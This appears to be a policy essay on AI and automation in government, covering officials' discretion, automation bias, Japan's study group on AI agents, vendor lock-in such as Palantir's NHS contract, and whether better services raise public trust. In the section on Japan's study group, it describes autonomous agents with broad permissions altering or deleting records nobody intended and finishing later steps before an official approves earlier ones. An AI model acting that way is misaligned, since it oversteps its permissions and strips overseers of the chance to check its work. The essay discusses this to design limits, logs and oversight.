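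Bovens and Zouridis wrote that, in principle, the software keeps the execution of legislation in line with the legislation itself, which is close to the ideal of a state governed by law. They cited research from 2000 that found that the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when an expert system, meaning software that encodes specialists' rules, fully supported them. In their update, they added that automation has made large agencies faster and in many respects fairer.

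Software can also leave a better record than an official's memory. If an agency keeps every version of its program, an auditor can find out who changed a line and when, and rerun old cases to see whom the change affected. Parliament could ask for a test like this before it votes, much as the city of Koriyama simulated different bonuses for siblings before choosing one.

This case is strong for simple rules applied to reliable data. It weakens as the law gets vaguer, because parliament wrote only the statute, not the specification that the program applies. If the specification is unlawful, it affects everyone it is applied to, as happened with Robodebt. The record is also useful only if somebody maintains it in a form that people can read, which the two Dutch agencies evidently hadn't done.

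Faithfully executing a bad law is a harder problem. Officials who find a rule absurd may quietly bend it, which protects the people whose cases they handle but hides the problem from parliament. A program that enforces the rule on everyone should expose the problem sooner, provided that complaints reach someone who can change the law. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials and judges enforced a harsh law for years before the problem came to light.

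### What officials still decide

Frontline discretion has survived better than the three-stage account suggests. Luo's (2024) research review, *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, found limited empirical support for a general transition to system-level bureaucracy. New technology changed or concealed officials' discretion and created new forms of it, but didn't eliminate human judgment. This is compatible with the high Dutch figures, because Luo also found the shift easier for large agencies that process standard cases than for organizations that depend on judgment.

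Officials often still control what goes into the computer. A caseworker who thinks the retired woman deserves her supplement can record the son as a visitor, and one who doesn't can record him as a resident. The program then applies the rule to the fact the caseworker chose. A Dutch study from 2007, which Zouridis and colleagues discuss, concluded that computers had concealed this discretion instead of moving it elsewhere. Managers who see uniform decisions on the screen may think officials treat everyone alike.

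In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI redistributes discretion across an organization. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but it includes some real cases. In the Spanish region of Valencia, software warns officials about possible irregularities in public contracts. The officials treat a warning as a starting point and can ignore it.

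Even there, the designers influence which contracts get attention. Dutch tax officials similarly use their own judgment on the returns of small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm selects the returns that reach them. An official can therefore have complete discretion over her cases without any say in which ones she receives.

### When the rule is a prompt

Rules that somebody wrote down and rules that a model learned from past cases both cope badly with new situations. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, explain why this is especially true of trained models. An official who meets an unusual case thinks about what the rule is for and adjusts her understanding of it before she decides. A trained model's developers can correct it only after it has made a decision, and only if they learn of the mistake.

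Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity, which the company relaxed for photos of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to work out whether the exception covered a baby who wasn't feeding, or a child who was no longer a baby. They could discuss such questions before deciding, but the automatic filter that came later just applied the boundary it had learned.

Language models don't fit this contrast well. Suppose the retired woman writes that her son is staying with her because a flood damaged his flat. Under a written rule, her household now has two adults and the supplement stops. A language model can interpret the letter in light of the supplement's purpose and treat her as still living alone. It could therefore reduce the rigidity that worried Bovens and Zouridis.

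The drawback of using a language model is that nobody can point to the rule behind a decision. If the agency tells the model to "take all relevant circumstances into account", it gives the software discretion. How the model uses that discretion depends on the company that trained it, the official who wrote the instructions and the documents the search step retrieves. Two people with the same facts may get different answers because one writes more clearly. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, and a new version may decide differently even if the agency hasn't changed its instructions.

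An agency can test how much wording affects the model's decisions by giving it several hundred old cases, rewording the letters without changing the facts, and counting how often the decision changes. It can also limit the model to extracting facts, such as how long the son is staying, and leave the decision to a written rule. That makes the rule visible again but brings back some of the rigidity of fixed rules.

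The line between officials and designers is also becoming less clear. Akinai (2026) reports in *Government AI "Gennai" Launches an AI Agent Environment* that Gennai's new tools let Japanese officials build their own agents. If an official writes instructions for handling a type of request and other ministries copy them, that official has become a system designer, perhaps without realizing it.

### Thirty-six seconds per case

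Agencies usually guard against errors by having an official check the result, but understaffed offices introduce automation because they lack the time for such work. If a program decides 100,000 claims a year and the agency has 1,000 hours to review them, officials have 36 seconds for each, enough to read a name and an amount. If they review a random one in twenty, they have 12 minutes for each but never see the other 95,000.

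People also tend to trust a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. The 2000 study of expert systems found the most errors where the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that screen-level bureaucracy might be the worst of the three forms. Under it, the program may lack information needed for the decision while the official no longer checks its suggestions.

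This is a single old study, and reviewers don't always accept the computer's result. Tsukuba's care committees changed it in about 15% of cases, but they had a doctor's opinion, an assessor's notes and colleagues to discuss the case with. An official who sees only the program's result and an "approve" button has no basis for disagreeing.

An official who reviews the system's decisions also has an incentive to approve them, because she can say that the system recommended a wrong decision but has to explain the delay if she rejects a correct one. An agency can test how effective its reviews are by including some deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

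In the longer run, automation may leave too few people who can check it. The police officers, prosecutors and judges who used to handle Dutch speeding cases knew the law, whereas the collection agency's staff mostly entered data, verified addresses and dealt with payments the computer couldn't process. The student grant agency kept a few experienced officials to handle objections, but they had learned the work when people still decided ordinary cases.

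New officials will see mainly the cases that the program can't handle, which are the worst ones to learn on. In an aging country, this loss of training coincides with the retirement of the most experienced staff. An agency could let trainees decide a random sample of ordinary claims without seeing the program's answers. Trainees would learn the job, and a senior official could review the cases where they and the program disagreed to find errors by either. This would use some of the staff time that the program had saved.

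### Japan's study group on AI agents

Japan is now working out how much of this checking its towns can do. In July 2026, the interior ministry convened a study group on AI in understaffed local governments, with AI agents as one of its main subjects. About 74% of local governments used AI in October 2025, but hardly any used agents outside trials, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026). The group is due to publish an interim report by the end of March 2027 and a final report around summer 2027.

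A paper that the interior ministry prepared for the first meeting distinguishes two kinds of agent. One kind, the workflow agent, follows steps that someone has set in advance. When an official requests a business trip, for example, one agent drafts the itinerary and the official confirms it. Other agents then check it against the travel rules and the budget, and approve it automatically if they find no problem.

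An autonomous agent chooses the steps itself. A resident might report a new address and ask the town's agent to handle everything the move requires. The agent would work out which procedures apply, put them in order and carry them out in several computer systems. The designers of a workflow agent have discretion over its procedure, but even the designers of an autonomous agent don't know in advance what it will do.

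According to the ministry, an autonomous agent loses much of its usefulness if a town restricts its permissions too tightly, but with broad permissions it may change or delete records in ways that nobody intended. The paper suggests limiting what an agent may do as well as which data it may access. It also warns that an agent could finish several later steps while an official is still considering whether to approve an earlier one. The official would then be deciding whether to undo work that other offices may already have relied on.

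According to the ministry's minutes, participants at the first meeting pointed out that having staff check every case wouldn't save enough work. One suggestion was that AI systems could eventually audit each other. Kyoto prefecture is already testing a similar approach, in which three agents independently examine the same invoice, one each from the standpoint of the department that ordered the work, the treasury and the auditors. Staff check less when the agents agree and concentrate on the differences when they don't.

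How well this works depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of faulty invoices. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same one only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If they run on the same language model and misread the same ambiguous clause, the figure could be close to 10%, and their agreement would add very little to a single agent's check.

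The ministry's paper also sketches how much AI might decide in different services. AI could decide the routine registration of a move by itself, but for public assistance and long-term care it would only do a first screening, which an official would then check. This sensibly keeps people involved where a mistake does the most harm. But those officials would already have the computer's answer in front of them, which is the arrangement most exposed to automation bias.

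An earlier ministry panel on legal questions concluded that an official probably needs to be involved in a formal decision as long as AI can't give adequate reasons for it. Language models may make the requirement for adequate reasons too easy to meet, since they can write fluent reasons for wrong decisions as well as right ones.

By the third meeting, on November 4, participants were discussing who should answer for an agent's work. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, they wanted logs showing whose instructions an agent acted on, what information it used and how it reached its conclusion. The meeting papers also stated that municipalities would struggle to decide alone how much authority to give an agent, and included a request for guidelines from the national government.

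The consulting firm PwC told the group about foreign companies that decide in advance to send a case back to a person if it exceeds a certain sum or the AI's confidence is too low. A town that copied this would have to choose a confidence threshold. If it sent officials every case in which the AI was less than 95% confident, rather than 80%, more residents would reach a human, but staff would have less time for each of them. A town with a single IT official will probably keep the system's default threshold.

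## What vendors and central platforms control

When a town keeps a system's default threshold, the supplier has in effect chosen it. Many governments are in this position because they buy AI instead of building it. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes the US senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in state and local government, which has fewer people who could develop such tools.

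### How a purchase transfers power

Suppose a town buys software that ranks applications for home care by urgency. By default, it ranks people who live alone above those who live with a relative. This seems sensible, so nobody at the town hall asks how it treats an 80-year-old woman who lives with her 85-year-old husband. In the second year, the supplier updates the model, and some applicants move down the list even though the council has changed nothing.

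In the third year, the council votes to make dementia count for more in the software's ranking. The town can't make the change itself because the supplier owns the code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a case. The supplier asks for €80,000 and six months. The official who bought the software has retired, so only the supplier's staff understand the ranking well enough to judge whether that price is fair.

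The vendor made policy when it ranked people who live alone first, because nobody in government had made that choice. Reading the settings before signing would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't have made the €80,000 amendment any cheaper. The council knows what it wants changed and has the right to order it, but may decide it can't afford to. The right to leave the supplier would help with the price, but not with a default the council never learns about.

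Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019) is mainly about vendors making policy. One of its examples is software that American courts use in sentencing. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a model that ignores gender may overstate the risk a woman poses, but one that includes it may give a man and a woman with the same record different scores. A legislature could defend either choice. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the evidence suggested that the state government had left the choice to the vendor.

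Mulligan and Bamberger blame the way agencies buy software. An agency normally has to give reasons for a new rule it writes, but when it buys a system that contains the same rule, it treats the purchase like any other contract. They propose "contestable design", in which software shows officials the settings that involve value judgments and lets people keep revising them.

Lock-in lets a supplier charge more than an equally good rival. If switching suppliers costs a town S and the next contract would last T years, switching is worthwhile financially only if it saves more than S/T a year. With S = €300,000 and T = 5, the current supplier can charge up to €60,000 a year more than the rival without giving the town a financial reason to leave. S tends to grow as staff build more of their work on the supplier's tools.

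### Palantir and the English health service

The Federated Data Platform of England's National Health Service (NHS) connects records that hospitals and regional health boards keep in separate systems, for uses such as scheduling operations. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) reports that a consortium led by the American company Palantir won the contract ahead of rivals including Oracle and IBM. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but NHS England, which runs the service, committed to only the first three years, which NHS England valued at £182 million in its award notice.

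Palantir had an advantage because the NHS had used its Foundry software during the pandemic. In June 2023, before choosing a supplier for its new platform, NHS England began a 12-month, £24.9 million contract with Palantir to move those services from Foundry to the new platform (Contracts Finder, 2023). The trade journal HSJ reported that there was no open tender and that rivals called the deal unfair. Palantir then won the main contract with a platform also based on Foundry.

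The £24.9 million is a rough guide to the cost of leaving, although some of it presumably paid for keeping the old services running. Spread over five years, it comes to about £5 million a year, or about a tenth of the new platform's average annual cost of £47 million.

NHS England argues that it has avoided lock-in. According to its *Contract explainer*, hospitals' main patient records stay in other systems, users can export their data at any time, and the contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. Palantir may not sell NHS data or train AI models on it. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned, which is a common way of describing things such as patients, beds and dates. Its own staff maintain many of the national applications. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS Federated Data Platform* adds that the contract specifies open standards, which should make the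 platform easier to replace.

These substantial safeguards leave Palantir less room to make policy than the supplier in the home care example, but they do less to make leaving the platform easy. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. A hospital that moves to another vault can take what it has built, but has to leave behind some of the tools it used. Hennessy agreed that the organisations most at risk of lock-in are those that had very little before. Those organisations also seem to benefit most from the platform.

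The contract's break clause was of limited use. The government could let the contract end in March 2027 if it gave notice by December 2026, about 90 days ahead. But *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the health minister, James Frith, expects buying a replacement to take 18 months. To switch in March 2027 without a gap, the NHS would have had to start buying a replacement around September 2025, only a year and a half after the contract began.

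On November 16, 2026, Frith announced that the contract would run until 2029 and that the new tender would start in the second half of 2027. If the tender starts in July and takes 18 months, the winner will have about three months to take over before the contract ends in March 2029. If it starts in December and takes as long, it will finish after the contract ends. By then the platform will be harder to replace, because every hospital and regional board is expected under NHS planning guidance to be using it by 2028/29, according to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*. The government may well need one of the two further one-year extensions that the contract allows.

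Campaigners disagreed about the government's decision to end the FDP contract in 2029. In *WIN* (2026), Good Law Project celebrated it and said it expects the transition to begin in January. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers were continuing the contract for two more years when they could have ended it now. Frith hasn't said whether Palantir may bid again.

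Nobody knows yet whether the platform is worth the dependence it creates. A minister told parliament it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. Hennessy warned that hospitals can shorten a waiting list by removing people who have died or already had treatment, which doesn't get anyone else seen sooner. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report is due in 2029, by which time the NHS should already have chosen the next supplier.

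Palantir also receives more attention than its share of the money would suggest. The British government spends about £10 billion a year on cloud services, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, and competition is often weak:

| Contract | Supplier | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS data platform | Palantir consortium | Up to £330 million over 7 years | Several bidders |
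| NHS transition to that platform | Palantir | £24.9 million for 1 year | No open tender |
| Tax authority's cloud services | Amazon Web Services | £472 million over 10 years | One bidder |
| Defence ministry | Palantir | £240 million | No competitive tender |

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, argues that dependence on Microsoft is a bigger problem than Palantir (McCluggage, in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named Microsoft and Amazon alongside Palantir and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with relying on so few companies. The government has since agreed to write a strategy to end lock-in. But its financial systems don't allow it to publish what its departments spend on digital transformation each year, according to the Science and Technology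 Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

### Japan's standard software

Central platforms can also move decisions away from elected councils, even if no company gains power. Japanese municipalities used to have their software customized. The 2018 report that set the goal of running municipalities with half the staff recommended ending this, and in 2019 another study group proposed that towns adopt standard specifications and adjust their procedures to fit the software. A 2021 law then required municipalities to use standard systems for 20 kinds of work, including resident registers, local taxes, child allowances, public assistance and long-term care insurance. Most were supposed to switch by March 2026, many of them to a shared government cloud.

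The ministry responsible for each kind of work writes the specification, which lists the functions a system must have, may have and must not have. In principle, towns can't customize anything. If a council wants a scheme of its own, such as help with medical bills, the town has to run it on a separate system that exchanges data with the standard one.

The council can still vote for whatever it likes, but the price may change its mind. Suppose it wants to pay 80 families an extra ¥60,000 a year, or ¥4.8 million in total. If the separate system costs ¥4 million a year, administration nearly doubles the cost of the scheme. (These figures are invented, and under the old arrangement the town would also have had to pay its supplier for the change.)

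Imai had objected to the plan in 2018. Ministries change the rules on tax, insurance, welfare and schools almost every year, towns add local schemes, and one resident may depend on several of these at once. Imai argued that towns customized their software because they couldn't do their daily work otherwise, so a legal ban on customization would create more work. The 2019 group thought much of the customization had nothing to do with the quality of administration. A list of what towns had changed, and why, would help settle this disagreement.

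Cost is the clearest problem so far. A survey by the association of mayors of Japan's core cities, a group of larger regional cities, forecast that running costs would slightly more than double after the move. It doesn't show whether staff have more or less work. Towns that already shared a cloud were likely to pay more because they had made many of the possible savings. The deadline probably weakened towns' bargaining position, since most of them needed the same few suppliers at the same time. In January 2025, the government expected 2,989 of 34,592 systems to miss the deadline.

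The case for central systems is still strong. Small towns can't hire engineers, and 71% of local governments say they lack the staff they need for cybersecurity. When every town stores data differently, each change in the law requires many separate updates, and these differences slowed national payments during the pandemic. A common format also makes it easier to move data between suppliers, which can make a town less dependent on its vendor, though standardization can also make it more dependent on the ministry.

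Japan's national network of resident registers, an older central platform, confirms people's details for other agencies without needing AI. As a result, about 39 million pensioners no longer have to return a yearly form about their circumstances. If an official needed five minutes to process each form, this would save about 3.3 million hours a year, the work of some 1,600 full-time officials.

Imai argues that when the town of Yamatsuri stayed out of this network for a time, its choice affected only its own residents. That is a good argument for letting a town choose less convenience, but a weaker one for letting it choose less security, because a badly protected town can expose every other town on the network.

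In its 2026 paper for the advisory council on local government, the interior ministry suggested that the state should play a larger role in AI and cybersecurity. It also suggested that digital technology has made it less important for the office handling a case to be near the resident. Fast, uniform services might therefore move to prefectures or the state.

One participant in the council's discussions distinguished tasks that went to municipalities because only a nearby office could do them when the work was done on paper from tasks that belong there because local people should decide. National law sets the child allowance, so paying it through a central system takes no choice away from municipalities. But the number of extra points for siblings who apply for nursery places is a local choice, as it was in Koriyama, so standard software should let each municipality set it.

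A ministry's specification does better than a vendor's hidden default on the test for technocratic rule, because a minister has to answer for it in the national parliament. But the voters of a single town can't remove that minister. Imai also objects to treating municipalities as the lowest branch of the state. In Imai's view, a town can leave much of its administration to other bodies and remain a political community, as long as the town office still helps residents find the right body.

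### What it costs to keep control

In-house engineers make every other remedy more effective, because someone has to check the system's settings, question its price and plan how to leave the vendor. Greater Manchester built its own health data platform from separate components, so it can replace one without rebuilding the rest. This shows that the approach can work, but Greater Manchester is large and had years to do it. A town that spends €100,000 on software can't justify two engineers who cost €200,000 a year, but twenty such towns could share them for €10,000 each. Japan is trying a similar approach to costs, with a team of experts at the Digital Agency that helps towns check suppliers' quotes.

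Open standards and code ownership make it easier to leave a vendor, but they take work before they bring any benefit, as Japan's migration shows. Owning the code isn't enough if it runs only on the supplier's platform. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to get a guarantee from Palantir that the NHS data model contains none of the company's intellectual property. A town that owns its code can also publish it without waiting for a court order.

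Exit clauses are easy to write, but the NHS case shows the notice period must match the time it takes to find a replacement. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. Such a plan would be most useful before signing, while bidders still have to compete on the price of leaving.

Buying from domestic suppliers addresses the risk that a foreign company or government cuts off access or demands data, but a domestic supplier can still overcharge for contract amendments. The Dutch government says it will favor domestic and European suppliers for its AI plans, according to The Straits Times. Few of the most advanced models come from Europe, so the Dutch may have to accept weaker models or less competition.

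Japan is testing what it would lose by using domestic AI models in government. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks on Sakura Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the government cloud. From September to November 2026, officials were to compare these models' answers with those from models already in Gennai, without knowing which was which, and choose the answers they preferred. The agency plans to use the results in deciding what to buy next year.

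Hiding the models' names is sensible, because officials might otherwise favor a famous brand or a Japanese one. But people can prefer a well-written wrong answer, so the agency should also count errors on questions with known answers. The agency also wants to use government purchases to create steady demand for Japanese AI. That may be good industrial policy, but parliament should be able to see how much quality or money the government gives up for it.

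Gennai's design may protect the government more than the nationality of its models does. The applications sit in a layer above the models, so the agency can replace a model without rebuilding the whole system, though it would have to retest the applications.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a town more control. A town that runs one itself can keep the version it has tested, because no supplier can change it. But the town needs computers, someone to maintain them and perhaps some tolerance for errors. In the Japanese test on doctors' handwriting, the best model that a city could run itself did clearly worse than the commercial ones. Newer open models may narrow that gap, but the town would still need someone to install and test them.

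The easiest protection against vendors making policy is to list the value judgments in a system before buying it and have someone with political authority approve them. For the home care software, the list might fit on a page and cover who ranks first, what happens when data is missing, and who approves an update. This works only if the software goes through a purchasing process. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* warns that some AI proposals may bypass the usual tendering, in which case the council may never see the list.

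## Whether better services and automated decisions make government more legitimate

Most people who apply for home care will notice whether the carer comes, but they will never ask who chose the defaults in the software that ranks their application. Supporters of AI in government therefore hope that when AI improves a service, citizens will notice, credit the government, trust it more, and become more supportive of democratic institutions. If each of these four steps worked for half of the people who reached it, only about 6% would complete all four (0.5⁴).

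Governments often don't know whether AI has improved a service. Only 28% of countries systematically evaluate the results of their AI use, according to isoclivecivic's summary of the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*.

### Do good services create trust?

Van de Walle and Bouckaert, in *Public service performance and trust in government*, argue that good services increase trust only if people think of the services as part of government and hold the government responsible for their quality. In a British survey they cite, 55% of people named local councils when asked what they thought of as public services, but only 13% named central government. Any improvement also has to exceed people's expectations, which may rise as services get better.

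Some improvements are hard to notice. The Japanese pensioners who no longer have to return a yearly form, for example, are unlikely to feel grateful for the change. According to *En route to "zero bureaucracy and invisible government"* (Aoki, 2025), many governments are introducing or considering services that reduce or eliminate contact with citizens. As these services improve, people have less reason to think about who provides them.

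Even if people who are satisfied with public services trust the government more, the services may not be the cause. Someone who already distrusts the government may assume that its offices are slow and judge their own experience accordingly. Van de Walle and Bouckaert think causality can run both ways, depending on the context. They argue that failing services make it hard to trust a government, but good services don't guarantee trust. De Blok and Van der Meer, in *What You Get is What You Give*, also say that establishing whether satisfaction causes political trust is a serious challenge for researchers.

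Satisfaction with public services and trust in government can diverge widely. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which reports the OECD's latest trust survey, covering 33 member countries in 2025, found that 68% of people who had recently used administrative services, such as passport or benefit applications, were satisfied with them. Only 40% of all respondents trusted their national government, while 43% had low or no trust in it. In countries with data for all three survey rounds, satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 67% in 2025, but trust in the national government barely changed, from 43.2% to 42.7%.

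Services matter more for trust in the institutions that provide them than for trust in national government. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) links satisfaction with administrative services to a 5.4-point higher chance of trusting the civil service and a 4.1-point higher chance of trusting local government. Trust in national government depends more on whether people think it bases decisions on evidence and balances the interests of current and future generations.

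These figures allow a rough estimate of how faster decisions might affect trust in the civil service. Suppose AI speeds up an office so much that 20 more people in every 100 are satisfied with its speed. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) links satisfaction with speed to an 11-point higher chance of being satisfied overall, so about two more people in every 100 would be satisfied overall (20 × 0.11). If each of them became 5.4 points more likely to trust the civil service, about one more person in every 800 would trust it.

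This estimate treats correlations as causes, which the OECD warns against, and leaves out other possible improvements from AI, such as easier-to-use services. But the true effects would have to be many times larger than estimated for faster paperwork alone to noticeably change public trust.

Estonia fits this pessimistic estimate. More than 80% of recent users there are satisfied with administrative services, one of the highest shares in the OECD, but only 37% of Estonians trust their national government. In Greece, digital services helped cut processing times sharply, including for new pensions, and the share of users satisfied with the speed of services rose by four percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, trust in the national government fell from 32% to 24%, and trust in the civil service fell from 31% to 24%.

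The OECD suggests that trust in Greece may lag behind the improvements because the country's economic crisis was so deep. That is plausible, but a lag can explain away any disappointing result unless someone says in advance how long it should last.

The OECD's 2021 and 2025 figures for trust in Japan's national government aren't comparable, so the 22-point rise between them doesn't show that Japan succeeded in raising trust. In Japanese, the 2021 question asked about the "central government", while the 2025 question used a phrase that means roughly "the state's administrative bodies".

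### When towns lose services

Stronger evidence comes from places that lost services. In 2010, Italy ordered municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents, or 3,000 in mountain areas, to run ten basic services jointly with their neighbours. These included waste collection, local police and public registers. The reform was meant to increase efficiency, as office-sharing between small Japanese towns is, but it reduced residents' access to services.

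Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues (2024), in *Geographies of discontent*, compared 5,174 municipalities affected by the reform with 2,790 others over five national elections between 2001 and 2018. They measured how much the far-right vote changed in each group after the reform and attributed the difference between the groups to the reform. They estimated that it raised the far-right vote share by 1.5 percentage points and lowered the share of parties that favour redistribution by 2.2 points.

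The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. Before 2010, the two groups' trends matched only among the mountain towns, so the estimate for those towns is more reliable. The effect there was 0.9 points, or nine votes in a town where 1,000 people vote. The researchers also matched affected towns with similar unaffected ones, which brought the earlier trends closer together but didn't remove all doubt.

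The reform didn't change turnout or increase distrust of politicians, so a government that tracked only trust would have missed its political effect. Cremaschi and colleagues think residents became more worried about sharing scarce services with immigrants, while far-right parties increasingly linked the two issues. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence on votes, because it compares one group of people's attitudes in 2001 with a different group's in 2011, and both years came before the first deadline for sharing services in 2013.

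*A map of discontent* (Fregoni and Leonardi, 2025) found that Italian municipalities affected by hospital closures had higher populist vote shares in 2008, 2013 and 2018, after accounting for economic shocks. It treats the closures as independent of other local causes of populism. That is a strong assumption, since a hospital may close because its area is already in decline.

Neither study shows that people gave up on democracy, since voting for another party is a normal democratic response to losing a hospital. SDA Bocconi Insight also points out that the municipal study's researchers don't consider lost services the sole or root cause of the far right's success.

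It is also unclear whether restoring a service would win these voters back, because both studies examined the loss of services. Kampen, Van de Walle and Bouckaert (2006), in *Assessing the relation between satisfaction with public service delivery and trust*, found that a bad experience with a public agency affects trust much more than a good one. In Italy, voters have also heard years of party messages about immigration, which reopening an office may not offset.

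If bad experiences affect trust more than good ones, an AI system's worst mistakes may matter more for trust than its average speed. Suppose a bad experience lowers trust three times as much as a good one raises it. A system that pleases 60 people and lets down 25 would then reduce trust overall, because the 25 bad experiences would offset 75 good ones.

The same asymmetry supports using AI to keep existing services running. If a town hall loses a fifth of its staff and AI keeps waiting times the same, surveys will show no gain in satisfaction. But the town may have avoided the kind of loss that shifted votes in Italy. The fair comparison is with what would have happened without AI, which is much harder to measure than a change from last year.

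### What people say about automated decisions

When the OECD also asked people what they expected from AI in government, they had more faith in its efficiency than in its fairness. While 43% were confident that it would provide services better suited to their needs and 42% that it would cut costs, only 35% expected fair treatment and 34% transparency. More than a third weren't confident of any of the six benefits in the survey. South Koreans were more positive than most. Norwegians and Estonians were among the most skeptical, so good digital services don't necessarily make people enthusiastic about AI.

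*Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) reports that people in Japan and the United Kingdom are fairly open to AI for routine administration, but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. In both countries, people who trust the government are more willing to accept administrative AI. If trust is partly what makes people accept AI, governments with little trust will find it harder to introduce the systems that are supposed to restore it.

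In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, an older experiment, Starke and Lünich (2020) presented 572 people with political decisions made by EU politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants thought politicians deciding without AI gave citizens the most say. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, they consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. The experiment took place before most people had used a language model, and setting EU policy is very different from calculating a pension.

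People may care less about who decides once they know the result. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned them topics for a university course, though the process was identical in both cases. Whether participants liked their topic affected how they judged the allocation, but whether they were told a lecturer or an AI had made it did not.

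The stakes in that experiment were low, and someone who loses a care allowance may react very differently to a computer's decision. But if benefit claimants also care most about whether they are approved, satisfaction surveys will mainly measure an agency's approval rate. A program that approves 90% of claims gives 90% of claimants a reason to like it, even if every refusal is wrong.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research by Tom Tyler showing that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. That is a good reason to write clearer letters, but a fluent explanation of a mistaken refusal could work just as well. More people might then accept decisions that are no better than before, and an agency that judged its letters by the number of complaints would count this as a success.

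Most of this evidence is about attitudes to imagined systems. For example, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2025) used a conjoint experiment to study AI for processing permits such as immigration visas. Respondents in a conjoint experiment judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, so the design can separate the effect of human involvement from that of other features. But respondents who accept a hypothetical visa system don't face the consequences of its mistakes, such as having to leave the country.

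Agencies can learn more from what people do after a real decision. They can count how many refused claimants object, how many ask for an official when they have the choice, and how many never apply again. These counts are hard to interpret, since a refused claimant who doesn't object may agree with the decision or may not know how to challenge it. To find out, an agency could offer a random half of refused claimants a phone call with an official. If that group made more successful objections, some people in the other group had failed to object for reasons other than agreement.

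### Older people and the value of a human contact

Older people use pensions and care services the most, and they are also the most skeptical about AI in government. In the OECD survey, 41% of people aged 50 or over weren't confident that it would bring any of the six benefits listed, compared with 24% of those under 30. Older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, so general distrust of the state doesn't explain the difference. The OECD suggests that they may be less familiar with AI or more worried about losing human oversight. The 50-and-over group is very broad, though, and includes both people in their fifties who still work and 90-year-olds in nursing homes.

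The survey probably misses many of the people with the most to lose from digital services. The OECD set quotas to make the sample representative, but it collected answers online in most countries, which excluded people there who never go online. The survey is therefore a poor guide to digital exclusion, where people can't use a service because they lack the equipment, skills or confidence to use it online.

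Average waiting times can hide the same problem. Suppose 1,000 older people each wait 20 days for a benefit. The office moves online and closes its counter, so 850 of them wait two days and the other 150 wait 40. The average falls to 7.7 days, and most claimants in an online survey would be happy, but the people who most needed help now wait twice as long. To detect this, the office would have to report waiting times separately for people who apply on paper or by phone, and find those who no longer apply.

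Satisfaction also depends on why people need a service. The OECD cites a 2024 survey in ten EU countries that asked about events such as having a baby or retiring. In one country, 90% of users were satisfied with the services they used when they retired, but only 56% when someone close to them had died. Sharing data between agencies might spare a widow from reporting the death to five offices, but it wouldn't help her much if she needs someone to explain what will happen to her income.

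Human contact may also improve people's view of the state. Across the OECD, people who have used an administrative service in the past year are three percentage points more likely to trust the national government and four points more likely to trust the civil service. In Japan and South Korea, both gaps exceed ten points. The OECD thinks people there expect public services to be worse than they are, and that staff can act as "ambassadors" for public institutions.

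If that is right, Japan could damage its reputation by automating away the encounters that improve it. But the figures can't show that staff cause the difference in trust, because they count filling in an online form as using a service, and some distrustful people may avoid public offices. In Germany, Denmark, Finland and Norway, recent users of a service didn't have substantially more trust than non-users.

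Some people would rather not deal with a person. The retired woman in the earlier examples may be embarrassed to tell a clerk in her own town that she can't live on her pension, and an automatic payment would spare her that. But she needs a person when the program stops her supplement because her son is still registered at her address. An official is most useful to her if they can listen, look up her case and change the decision, rather than only read out what is on the screen.

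Agencies may therefore serve older people best by automating ordinary cases and using the staff time saved to answer the phone. This fits what people in Japan and Britain say they accept. But it depends on agencies keeping enough staff to answer, which is less likely if governments cut budgets before the savings arrive.

### Trust without control

Even if AI raised trust, government wouldn't necessarily become more legitimate. The OECD defines trust as the belief that an institution "will act consistently with" a person's "expectation of positive behaviour". Trust in this sense is largely a prediction about what the institution will do, while legitimacy is about whether it has the right to decide.

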